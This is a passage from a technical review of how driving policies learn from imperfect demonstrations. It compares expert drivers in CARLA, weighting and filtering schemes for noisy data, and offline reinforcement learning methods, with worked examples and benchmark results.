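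Three of these comparisons changed only the expert, not the student. Roach drove better than the Autopilot and produced a better student, though the puddles inflated the difference. The adjusted PDM-Lite hit pedestrians at least as often as the original but produced a better student. LEAD also produced a better student than PDM-Lite, although their driving scores matched. Once an expert drives competently, its score therefore poorly predicts how well it teaches.

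TransFuser++, trained on PDM-Lite's driving, outperforms earlier models trained on Think2Drive's driving on Bench2Drive. This is much weaker evidence, because the networks differed too. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes PDM-Lite's data as significantly stronger, but the figure it gives is PDM-Lite's own driving score, which does not measure how well models trained on its data drive.

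In the comparison by Holtz and colleagues, success rates range from 15 to 69 per cent for methods trained on Think2Drive data and from 55 to 73 per cent for those trained on PDM-Lite data. The weakest method trained on PDM-Lite, a version of their own network, does worse than the best one trained on Think2Drive.

The recordings also differ in the quality of their labels. In the supplement to their paper, Holtz and colleagues list the faults they found in the Think2Drive data supplied with Bench2Drive. Parked vehicles have no labels in most towns, some traffic lights have incomplete labels, and the boxes around many signs and pedestrians are in the wrong place. These faults could lower the score of a network that learns to detect objects while it learns to drive, and the expert could then be blamed even though none of the faults is in its actions. Holtz and colleagues add that neither the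 expert's code nor the route files are public, which makes it hard for others to correct or extend the data.

In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (October 2026) recorded two experts, PDM-Lite and Think2Drive, three times each on the same route with a hard-braking hazard. PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds every time, while Think2Drive's speed varied by an average of 3.02 m/s (about 11 km/h) between runs. The researchers argue that noisy or ambiguous demonstrations give a student unreliable speeds to learn from.

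One route is limited evidence, and variation between runs is not always harmful. If an expert brakes a little earlier on some runs and a little later on others, a student that learns the average still brakes. An expert that repeats itself exactly can still give poor demonstrations. The default PDM-Lite would brake for the same hidden pedestrian at the same point on every run, but the student would still see one van where the expert brakes and 19 similar vans where it doesn't. A student needs the expert to act consistently in situations that look the same on camera, and repeated runs of one route don't measure that.

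Aghajanzadeh and colleagues go further and don't copy the expert's speed at all. Their planner, CLAP-AD, learns the path by imitation but scores a range of possible speeds against calculated safety targets. For example, if the car has a distance d left in which to stop at a red light, stopping from speed v requires a deceleration of v²/(2d). That speed gets a full score if the deceleration is comfortable, and the score falls to zero as the required braking becomes too hard.

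On Bench2Drive, CLAP-AD raised the driving scores of two older networks, UniAD and VAD, by 28.5 and 32.7 points. The published versions of both had learned from Think2Drive. TransFuser v6 stayed within a few points of its original score. These results are consistent with Think2Drive's speeds being poor examples and LEAD's being good ones. But UniAD and VAD started with much lower scores, and CLAP-AD also changed how they plan their path, so the results do not show which expert teaches better.

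## Filtering, weighting and correcting flawed demonstrations

When no better expert can be recorded, engineers have to work with the recordings they have. They can delete the bad ones, reduce their influence on training, or correct their labels. Each option requires a way to tell good driving from bad, which the recordings seldom provide.

### The weighted cloning loss

Ordinary behavioural cloning gives every recorded action the same importance. Weighted cloning multiplies each action's term in the loss by a weight w, an estimate of the action's quality:

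L(π) = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the observation in sample i, aᵢ is the expert's action, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary cloning, and setting each weight to either 0 or 1 gives filtering. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), which is not about driving, describes a filter that ranks whole demonstrations by a quality score and discards a chosen fraction of the lowest-ranked ones. The engineer has to guess that fraction. If 30 per cent of the demonstrations are bad and the filter discards 10 per cent of all demonstrations, at least two thirds of the bad ones remain.

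Suppose ten samples show the same situation, a car approaching the back of a stationary queue. Seven drivers brake, and three habitual late brakers drive on. The loss is lowest when the policy's probability of braking equals the braking samples' share of the total weight. With equal weights, this probability is 70 per cent.

### Weights from an earlier copy of the learner

In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) first trained a policy by ordinary cloning. They then weighted each recorded action by the probability that this policy assigned to it, trained a new policy with those weights, and repeated the weighting and training. Each policy was an ensemble of five networks trained on separate parts of the data, with their probabilities averaged.

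In the example, the first policy brakes with probability 0.7. The braking samples then have a total weight of 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 and the others have 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the second policy brakes with probability 4.9/5.8, or 84 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of braking by 7/3, so the fifth policy brakes 98.6 per cent of the time.

If only four of the ten drivers brake, each round multiplies the odds of braking by 4/6 instead. The fifth policy brakes 12 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary cloning. The method strengthens whatever most drivers do, so it makes the policy worse when most of them brake late.

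Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the expert acts badly with the same small probability in every situation, but they concede that real errors more often depend on the situation. Late braking, for example, happens only where a driver needs to brake.

Agreement among the bad drivers can matter more than their number. For continuous actions such as steering, the weight is a probability density, so a minority who all steer at exactly the same angle can outweigh a majority whose angles are spread out. In experiments, the method did worse when the bad action was always zero than when it was random. Another comparison pooled recordings with noise rates from 5 to 100 per cent, so slightly more than half of the actions came from a random policy. The learner still matched the noise-free expert on all three tasks, presumably because the random actions did not cluster around one value. *Self-Imitation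 Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) describes another weighting method, wGAIL, which assumes that good demonstrations are more consistent than bad ones, an assumption that also fails when drivers share a bad habit.

These results come from simulated walking and running robots, with some further tests on simple control games. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the noise-free expert, the averages over four robots were:

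| Training | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Weights from an earlier copy | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Averaging five networks helped at least as much as the weighting did. Results also varied widely around the 0.75, from 1.06 on one robot to 0.36 on another. The full method takes 25 times as much computation as ordinary cloning because it trains five networks in each of five rounds.

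### Weights from confidence scores

Outside information about the quality of demonstrations can keep a policy from learning whatever most of them do. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses confidence scores that describe the quality of a small part of the data. Its method, 2IWIL, estimates scores for the rest and then weights the data by these scores.

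Suppose an annotator gives braking a confidence of 1 and continuing without braking a confidence of 0.1. If seven out of ten drivers brake, the policy brakes with probability 7/7.3, or 96 per cent. If only four brake, the probability is still 4/4.6, or 87 per cent.

The method assumes that the scores are right and that the scored samples resemble the rest. An annotator who considers late braking normal might reverse the two scores, and the policy would then brake only 19 per cent of the time, even with seven good drivers. Unlike the weighted cloning loss, 2IWIL also requires the learner to drive during training. In Sasaki and Yamashina's comparison, 2IWIL matched the noise-free expert on all three robots, while Wu and colleagues' other method, IC-GAIL, matched it on only one.

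When no annotator is available, a reward can supply the confidence scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) uses each demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence score in its tests of 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. In driving, a reward for progress alone would give high confidence to the demonstrators who brake late.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) introduced CAIL in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. CAIL trains a policy on weighted demonstrations while learning the weights from a separate outer loss that measures the policy's performance. They report that it can learn a successful policy without any optimal demonstrations. However, the method depends on the outer loss covering every relevant aspect of driving. An outer loss that counted only collisions, for example, would not reduce a driver's weight merely for never overtaking.

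### Weights from a small clean set

A third source is a small set of trusted demonstrations. An engineer can train a discriminator, a network that estimates how much a sample resembles the trusted ones, and use it to weight the samples in a larger mixed set. Xu and colleagues proposed one such method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), in 2022.

The mixed set contains good driving too, so the discriminator should not learn to reject all of it. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives DWBC's loss for the discriminator D. Without one extra input, it is

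L(D) = η·E_clean[−log D] + E_mixed[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_clean[−log(1 − D)]

E is an average over the clean or the mixed set, and η is the assumed share of good samples in the mixed set. The middle term treats every mixed sample as bad, and the last term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on good samples. Minimising the loss separately for each combination of situation and action gives

D = η · p_clean / p_mixed

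where p_clean and p_mixed are the frequencies of that combination in the two sets. Suppose every driver in the clean set brakes behind the queue, but only four of the ten in the mixed set do. With η = 0.4, D is 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. A policy that uses D as its weight always brakes, although most of the mixed data is bad.

This calculation assumes that the clean set covers the situation. If it contains no queues, p_clean is 0 for both actions, and the good braking samples lose their weight along with the bad ones. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) raises this objection and proposes weighting actions by whether they improve on the learner's own, an idea related to value-based selection in offline reinforcement learning. The problem is serious for driving because if the trusted driver never leaves the lane,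 the discriminator will give little weight to recordings of recoveries, which the learner needs most when it drifts.

A very small clean set is a problem even in situations it covers. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that a discriminator tends to become biased when the mixed samples far outnumber the trusted ones.

DWBC also gives its discriminator the log-probability of the action under the current policy. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that, with this extra input, the discriminator's output may not reflect how common a sample is in the expert's data. In that paper's experiments, which tested general control rather than driving, DWBC and a related method, DemoDICE, each did well on only one of two kinds of mixed data, one from a noisy expert and the other from a "full replay" task. A simpler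 weighting based on the ratio of frequencies did well on both.

| Source of the weight | Probability of braking, 7 of 10 drivers brake | Probability of braking, 4 of 10 drivers brake | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 70% | 40% | Bad actions are common |
| Earlier copy of the learner, five rounds | 98.6% | 12% | Most drivers are bad, or the bad ones agree closely |
| Confidence scores of 1 and 0.1 | 96% | 87% | The annotator shares the bad habit |
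| Discriminator with a clean set | 100% | 100% | The clean set lacks the situation or is too small |

### Wrong navigation commands in urban driving

*USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) tested a correction method on CARLA recordings with faulty navigation commands. The policy receives one of four commands: continue, left, straight or right. The command is an input, but a wrong one has much the same effect as label noise. Suppose a left turn needs a steering value of −0.5 and a right turn +0.5, and a tenth of the "left" commands belong to recordings of right turns. With squared loss, the policy learns to steer at 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 on a "left" command, a fifth less than the turn needs.

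The paper describes two kinds of noise in recorded actions. State-independent noise replaces the correct action with another at the same rate in every situation. With state-dependent noise, the situation affects both how often the correct action is replaced and which wrong action replaces it.

USN identifies suspicious samples by their high loss, because networks tend to learn the common, clean patterns first. This assumes that most labels are correct. For each of the highest-loss samples in a training batch, USN randomly picks an action other than the recorded one and trains the network to give it a lower probability, while still training on the recorded labels. If there are four commands and the recorded one is wrong, two of the other three are also wrong, so lowering the probability of a random one usually does no harm.

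The method selects B × (1 − U) samples, where B is the batch size and U is the calibration error, the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that U usually rises with noise within the range they recommend for the method. The method therefore usually selects fewer samples as the data get noisier, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

For the driving test, Yu and colleagues kept the correct commands for part of the CARLA data and trained a network on that part to predict the command from two images. The network then labelled the remaining data, and its mistakes served as the noise. These mistakes are probably most common where the images are ambiguous, such as on the approach to a junction.

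They then measured how often a command-correction module gave the right command, averaged over five random seeds:

| Training of the correction module | Stated noise rate 0.1 | Stated noise rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 31.73% | 32.92% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, a noise-tolerant loss | 35.11% | 33.90% |
| USN | 37.79% | 36.77% |

USN has a small but statistically significant lead in both columns. The module still gets less than 40 per cent of the commands right, while random guessing would get 25 per cent right. No car drove with the corrected commands, so the effect on driving is unknown.

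The noise rates are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the rate as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of data with correct commands, and states that ρ is below 0.5. The rate should then be above 0.5, but the reported results are for rates of 0.1 and 0.4. The rate as defined also includes every command the network had to guess, even any it guessed correctly.

USN's results are much stronger in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. With state-independent noise at a rate of 0.4, ordinary cloning averaged −72 points and USN averaged 218.

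### Speed weights and frame filtering in CARLA

Weighting can also do harm when the weights reflect something other than quality. Engineers often give rare classes extra weight so that a network learns to predict them. TransFuser++ did this for its eight target speeds. The most common target, zero, had a weight of 0.29 and a target of 16 m/s had a weight of 4.76, so a frame with the higher target counted about 16 times as much as a braking frame.

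When Zimmerlin and colleagues removed these class weights, the driving score on their short Town13 routes rose from 82 ± 1 to 85 ± 0 over three training seeds. They think the low weight on braking had hurt performance. Many braking frames show a car waiting at a red light and add little to training, but others show it stopping for a pedestrian. The low weight reduced the influence of both, so the network could ignore brief stops with little increase in its training loss.

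*PAD* (2026), a paper on choosing driving data, argues that a demonstration's rarity, coverage and difficulty cannot establish how much it will help a particular policy. It proposes valuing each demonstration by its effect on the policy instead.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also filtered individual frames. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s from the previous frame, or the angle to any point on the planned path changed by more than 0.5 degrees. These frames made up about 40 per cent of the data. They also kept a random 14 per cent of the remaining frames, which left 51 per cent of the full dataset. They doubled the number of training passes through the data to keep the number of parameter updates similar.

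On the competition's secret routes, the network scored 5.6 with the filter and 5.2 without it. That gap is within the random variation described earlier, so the result suggests that half the frames were unnecessary but doesn't show that removing them improved the driving.

The filter removes redundant frames rather than faulty ones. When a driver brakes late, the target speed changes sharply, so the filter keeps those frames. It can even increase the proportion of faulty frames. If 2 per cent of all frames had faulty targets that jumped from one frame to the next, the filter would keep them all, and they would make up almost 4 per cent of the smaller dataset.

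Some teams remove errors and duplicates in the same step. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, lists the clips its team discarded, including those with inconsistent map data, those with object boxes that no camera image supports, and those that duplicate another drive. For one dataset, the team also removed clips in which the car leaves the marked drivable area. This rule removes both bad driving and bad maps, but it could also discard useful recoveries.

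### Finding corrupted driving data by vote

*Self-Supervised Data Quality Scoring for Offline RL in Driving*, a Stanford course project by Gasiorowski, tested whether a group of networks could find corrupted samples without labels or trusted data. He altered 10, 30 or 50 per cent of a CARLA dataset by changing measurements, swapping in plausible actions from elsewhere, or mismatching successive moments. He marked a sample as suspicious if most of the ten networks classified it as inconsistent with the rest.

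| Share corrupted | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 82% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 68% | 50% |

The AUC is the probability that a corrupted sample gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is calculated from the corruption rates. At 10 per cent corruption, the vote ranked the samples well but was barely more accurate than treating every sample as clean. At 50 per cent, the ranking was not much better than chance, as expected for a method that judges samples against the bulk of the data.

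The evidence is preliminary. The project gives two different AUCs for ten networks at 30 per cent corruption, 0.76 and 0.82. Gasiorowski writes that he trained an offline reinforcement learning model on the filtered data but reports no results. The corruption was also artificial and was designed to break the relationships between parts of a sample. A driver who habitually brakes late leaves those relationships intact, so his driving would probably pass the vote.

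Other quality scores may share this weakness. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, concludes that scores based only on actions miss structural defects that harm a policy. It distinguishes demonstrations that look unusual from those that make the policy worse. In driving, a smoothness score would give a low score to a necessary emergency stop and a high score to driving smoothly through a red light.

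### Checking each manoeuvre during recording

An engineer who controls the recording can check each demonstration before storing it. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, did this with CARLA's autopilot, which chooses its direction at junctions at random. At each starting point, his program listed the possible manoeuvres at the next junction from the map. It then let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds and classified the manoeuvre by how far the car had turned, with 25 degrees as the threshold for a left or right turn. It kept the recording only if the manoeuvre was possible there and still needed for the planned balance of turns.

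The program collected 448 recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving. Even with this balance, 89 per cent of the training samples showed straight driving, because most of each recording shows the car approaching or leaving the junction. A second filter removed short sequences without a clear steering direction, but it also removed some of the moments when a car begins to turn.

The check confirms that the car turned left but does not measure how well it made the turn. The autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs, and there was no other traffic. The check also did not detect a conflict in the inputs. The policy received a path from the map that always took the first available branch, so before a turn the path could point in a different direction from the one the expert took.

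Kieto also corrected the labels of human drivers who steered with a keyboard, where each key is either pressed or not. He smoothed the steering using a filter with a 0.2-second time constant, which lags by 0.2 seconds, or four samples at his recording rate, when the steering changes at a steady rate. If the car followed the raw key presses, the smoothing would replace jerky labels with late ones, which may be worse.

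Kieto observed the finished policy driving alone for hours without a collision, on familiar and unfamiliar routes, but he says he did not log these observations as a benchmark. He also did not train a policy on unchecked recordings for comparison, so the benefit of the check is unmeasured.

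## Offline reinforcement learning from driving data of mixed quality

Filtering and weighting demonstrations requires outside information about which recorded actions were good. Offline reinforcement learning gets this information from the rewards stored with the recordings. If late braking often ends in a collision, it receives less reward than early braking, even when most of the drivers brake late. The learner can then choose the rarer, better action without an annotator or a set of trusted demonstrations. However, it also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody in the data took, and it can't try them out.

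### How rewards favour the better action

Most offline methods estimate Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the car takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count less. The critic is the network that estimates these values, and the actor is the policy.

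In the earlier example, ten drivers approach the back of a stationary queue and only four brake in time. Suppose drivers who brake lose 1 point for the delay. Of those who drive on, half crash and lose 10 points, and the other half lose nothing. The Q-values are then −1 for braking and −5 for driving on. A cloned policy brakes 40 per cent of the time, but a policy that takes the action with the higher Q-value always brakes.

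Because each estimate builds on the one for the next step, a learner can also combine parts of different drives. If one driver enters a roundabout well but leaves it badly, and another does the reverse, the policy can learn the first driver's entry and the second driver's exit. *D4RL* (Fu et al., 2020) calls this stitching.

### When the data lack an action

Now suppose all ten drivers brake. The data contain no outcome for driving on, but the critic is a neural network and outputs a value for it anyway. If that value happens to be +2, the policy drives into the queue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the car would crash, and the crash would correct the estimate. Offline, the error stays and spreads to earlier steps. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the step before, that step's target becomes +1.8 instead of −0.9.

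The policy also tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, because it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a planner chooses among 4,096 candidate paths that are all equally good, and the critic's errors are independent with a typical size of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 3.6 too high. Real errors are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Fu and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can produce diverging Q-values even when they train only on an expert's recordings. A consistent expert tries few alternatives, so the critic has to estimate the values of more actions without data.

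### Three ways to restrain the learner

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the data lack. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, gives a simplified form of the loss that the critic minimises:

α·(E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_rec)]) + L_Bellman

E is an average over the data, a_rec is the recorded action, and L_Bellman is the squared difference between the estimate and its target. The sum covers all possible actions, so the first term is large whenever any action has a high value. The second term subtracts the value of the recorded action, so a high value for that action is not penalized. If all ten drivers brake and the estimated values are −1 for braking and +2 for driving on, the bracket equals 3.05. It shrinks to 0.05 if the value of driving on falls to −4, so training lowers this false value.

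The penalty also distorts values that the data do support. Suppose four drivers brake and six drive on, and the critic can set each value freely. With α = 1, braking gets −1.7 instead of −1, and driving on gets −4.5 instead of −5. The gap narrows as α grows. Above about 19 in this example, driving on gets the higher value only because it is more common, and the policy makes the same mistake as the majority.

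Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates a value V(s) for each situation from the recorded actions alone, by minimising

E[|τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With τ = 0.5, V is the average of the recorded actions' values, which is −3.4 for the four drivers who brake and the six who drive on. With τ = 0.9, the loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same size, and V rises to −1.57, close to the value of the better action. The critic's target becomes r + γ·V(s′), which can be computed without an action from the policy. IQL then trains the policy by cloning the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β·(Q − V)). With β = 1, the policy brakes 97 per cent of the time.

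A third approach keeps an ordinary actor and critic and adds a cloning term to the actor's objective. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use a version of it. Written as a quantity to maximise, it is

E[A(s, a)·log π(a | s)] + α·E[log π(a_target | s)]

In the first term, the policy chooses the action a, and the advantage A is the Q-value of a minus the average Q-value over the policy's own choices. In the second term, a_target is normally the recorded action. The policy in the mixed example brakes 87 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 50 per cent of the time with α = 10.

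| Method | Four of ten drivers brake | All ten brake, and the critic starts with +2 for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 40% | 100% |
| Highest Q-value, no restraint | 100% | 0% |
| CQL, α = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| IQL, β = 1 | 97% | 100% |
| Actor-critic with cloning term, α = 1 | 87% | 33% |

The cloning term does poorly in the last column because it counteracts the false value without correcting it. Once α reaches 3, the false value completely overrides the cloning term. The two α's multiply different quantities, so a setting that suits CQL doesn't indicate the right setting for an actor-critic.

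None of these methods helps if all ten drivers brake late. The data then contains only late braking, and the restraints keep the policy close to the data. Offline reinforcement learning can find the best driving in a mixed dataset, but it can improve little on a suboptimal expert whose driving never varies.

### Datasets with known grades of quality

The driving tasks in *D4RL* are an early attempt to measure these effects. Two use the traffic simulator Flow, where the policy controls vehicles on a ring road or at a merge to keep traffic moving. One Flow dataset comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that PDM-Lite also uses, and another comes from random accelerations. Two other tasks use CARLA, with camera images of only 48 by 48 pixels. In one, the car follows a lane around a figure of eight. In the other, it has to navigate a small town, although the hand-written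 controller that collected the data turned at random at junctions.

Fu and colleagues found that many algorithms had some success with Flow and with lane following, but that undirected data, such as the random turns, caused difficulty. Mixtures were also difficult, since on simulated walking robots most algorithms did about as well with a blend of expert and mediocre data as with mediocre data alone. The CARLA tasks don't include datasets graded by driver quality, so they can't be used to measure how results change as the driver gets worse.

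*AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024) varied the driver directly. Its three tasks are highway driving, driving through a stretch where the number of lanes falls, and overtaking slower vehicles that block the way (called "cut-in" in the paper). The policy receives numbers, such as the speeds and distances of nearby vehicles, instead of images, and it controls acceleration and lane changes. The reward favours the desired speed and useful lane changes and penalises short gaps and accidents.

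They trained a driver by reinforcement learning and recorded it when fully trained ("final"), partly trained ("medium") and untrained ("random"). Two more datasets mix the final recordings half and half with medium or random ones. A "human-like" dataset comes from hand-written models of human driving, and the highway task also has recordings of real drivers on US Highway 101. That makes 19 datasets of about a million steps each. The researchers trained seven algorithms on every dataset, with five random seeds. Averaging their published scores over the algorithms gives:

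| Data | Highway | Lane reduction | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 1390 | 953 | 1232 |
| Final and medium | 1240 | 702 | 1015 |
| Medium | 1238 | 600 | 1353 |
| Final and random | 794 | 300 | 1095 |
| Random | 677 | 279 | 1019 |
| Human-like | 833 | 983 | 1067 |
| Real drivers | 1342 | – | – |

Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that the medium data gave the best overall performance in the cut-in task, although the final data contain the best driving. In the other two tasks, the final data gave clearly better performance than the medium data.

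In cut-in, the medium data's lead comes mostly from BCQ and PLAS, two methods that restrict the policy to actions like the recorded ones. BCQ scored 1155 with final data and 1607 with medium data, and PLAS scored 1110 and 1596, but ordinary cloning and IQL did better with the final data. Cloning scored 1712 with final data and 1635 with medium data. A partly trained driver may try a wider range of actions and so give the critic more to learn from, but the paper does not test this.

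The differences between algorithms are as large as those between datasets. The next table averages each algorithm's scores over the three tasks.

| Algorithm | Final | Final and medium | Medium | Final and random | Random | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 1415 | 1043 | 1113 | 574 | 567 | 1002 |
| Actor-critic with cloning term | 914 | 559 | 565 | 651 | 460 | 603 |
| BCQ | 1329 | 1252 | 1423 | 698 | 672 | 1213 |
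| CQL | 1157 | 1025 | 974 | 470 | 210 | 773 |
| IQL | 1508 | 1440 | 1419 | 597 | 501 | 1232 |
| EDAC | 811 | 802 | 821 | 840 | 827 | 786 |
| PLAS | 1209 | 776 | 1130 | 1276 | 1370 | 1118 |

IQL's score hardly fell when medium data replaced half or all of the final data, while cloning's fell by more than a fifth. IQL lost this advantage when the mix included random data. PLAS did better with random data than with final data. On the highway, it scored 1543 from random driving, almost as much as cloning scored from the best data, which shows that a learner can get a lot from rewards even when nearly every demonstration is bad.

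Stable scores across datasets of different quality are a good result only if the scores are also high. EDAC, which trains several critics and avoids actions on which they disagree, has the most stable scores. In cut-in, it scored 946.17 with all six datasets, probably because it settled on the same simple behaviour whatever the data contained.

### Rewards and safety costs in MetaDrive

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSRL, a collection that records a separate cost for safety violations because a single reward can hide a trade-off between speed and safety. It has nine MetaDrive tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic, and 9,000 recorded drives. The researchers trained driving policies under different cost limits, so the recordings range from timid to reckless. They then removed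 drives with nearly the same reward and cost as many others.

The results are scaled so that a cost of 1 is the permitted limit. Averaged over the nine tasks, cloning all the recordings gave a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.06. Cloning only the safe recordings reduced the cost to 0.58 but also reduced the reward to 0.18. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past observations and a desired reward and cost, did best. It matched the reward from cloning all the recordings and had an average cost of 0.80, but it still exceeded the limit in two of the nine tasks.

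The methods based on Q-values drove either too recklessly or too cautiously. A version of BCQ with a cost penalty earned a reward of 0.54 at a cost of 2.05, while CPQ had almost no cost but a reward of −0.06, presumably because its car hardly drove. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods must estimate cost as well as reward. A cost estimate that is slightly too low makes the policy reckless, and one that is too high makes it timid.

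DSRL also includes filters that change the data in controlled ways:

- The density filter thins out the recordings.
- The discarding filter removes drives within a chosen range of reward and cost. Removing the safe, successful ones, for example, leaves a dataset in which high reward always comes with high risk.
- The noise filter changes the recorded outcome of some dangerous drives so that they appear safe and successful.

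The noise filter doesn't change the actions, so it creates neither executed noise nor label noise. It can't affect ordinary cloning, which ignores rewards, but it does affect a learner that selects its examples by their outcomes. Liu and colleagues used it to falsify up to 10 per cent of the dangerous recordings and found that some methods, including CPQ, performed much worse. They tested the filter on other simulated robots but not on MetaDrive, so its effect on driving remains unmeasured.

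### A cloned driver with added noise

Noguchi and Yamamoto at Toyota applied offline reinforcement learning to a camera-based driving policy. They used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and stages hazards in them. Their network is based on VADv2, which chooses one of 4,096 candidate paths. They first trained it to clone human driving, then trained it further on a fixed set of simulated drives.

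The researchers collected this set with deliberately imperfect drivers. One was VAD, an older behavior-cloned network, with random errors added to its predicted waypoints at a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The car followed the altered path, so this is executed noise. Another driver picked one of the 4,096 paths at random at every step, and a third was VADv2 with added noise. For each dataset, the researchers ran their drivers through the training scenes 12 times, starting a new drive every three seconds of a scene.

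Colliding, leaving the road or leaving the route incurred a 10-point penalty and ended the drive. A smaller penalty at every step depended on how far the recorded action was from a pseudo-expert's action. To construct the pseudo-expert's action, the researchers found the two points on the human's recorded route nearest to the car, blended the human's onward paths from those points, and chose the candidate, out of 4,096, most similar to the blended path. The pseudo-expert serves much the same purpose as the recovery labels of Tian and colleagues.

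The pseudo-expert's action also replaced the recorded action as the target of the cloning term. The original *D4RL* paper predicted that methods that stay close to the behaviour policy may fail when that policy is bad. The Toyota experiment tests staying close to a better target instead. All rows below use the VADv2 network. The two columns on ordinary driving cover 137 scenes, and the last column covers 20 scenes with a staged hazard, such as a vehicle cutting in from the side.

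| Training | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, staged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning human driving | 34.1% | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| Cloning the pseudo-expert, no rewards | 31.8% | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, cloning term copies the noisy driver | 16.0% | 69.3% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL, cloning term copies the pseudo-expert | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% |

The policy that stayed close to the noisy driver's behaviour had the fewest collisions with staged hazards, but it covered only 16 per cent of the average route. Noguchi and Yamamoto call it overly conservative. Yet it also collided in 69 per cent of ordinary scenes, which is surprising for a cautious policy. The other traffic in the simulator does not react, so other vehicles may have run into the policy's car after it stopped, but Noguchi and Yamamoto do not report which vehicle hit the other.

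With the pseudo-expert as the target, the policy completed more than three times as much of the route. Cloning the pseudo-expert without using rewards led to lower completion and more collisions. Without the cloning term, the policy hit 87.3 per cent of the staged hazards and completed 21.6 per cent of the route, as one would expect from false Q-values.

### Which mixture of noise worked best

The choice of recorded drivers also had a large effect. The next comparison covers all the mixtures without VADv2 data. For it, Noguchi and Yamamoto set the weight of the cloning term to 0.2, instead of the 0.1 used for their main results.

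| Recorded drivers | Ratio | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, staged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, noise 0.1 | – | 36.7% | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 | – | 40.7% | 58.4% | 45.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.4 | – | 70.9% | 38.7% | 69.4% |
| Noise 0.1 and 0.2 | 1:1 | 42.3% | 55.1% | 28.9% |
| Noise 0.2 and 0.4 | 1:1 | 46.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Noise 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 1:1:1 | 47.0% | 54.7% | 51.2% |
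| Noise 0.2, 0.4 and random | 5:6:1 | 46.7% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Noise 0.2, 0.4 and random | 5:5:2 | 60.6% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Noise 0.2, 0.4 and random | 1:1:1 | 63.1% | 43.8% | 69.5% |
| Noise 0.2 and random | 5:1 | 60.9% | 47.4% | 71.3% |
| Noise 0.2 and random | 1:1 | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |
| Random only | – | 67.0% | 45.3% | 74.2% |

Policies trained on the nine datasets that included some VADv2 driving had collision rates of 58.6 to 83.1 per cent with staged hazards. The researchers observe that VADv2 sways from side to side and suggest that this acts like extra noise.

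They attribute the whole pattern to the critic's value estimates. In very random data, most actions are absurd, such as swerving on a straight road, so the critic rates driving straight ahead highly by comparison, and the policy keeps going when it should stop. In data with little noise, the driver repeats the same few actions, which often end in collisions. The critic gives these actions low values, and the policy becomes cautious.

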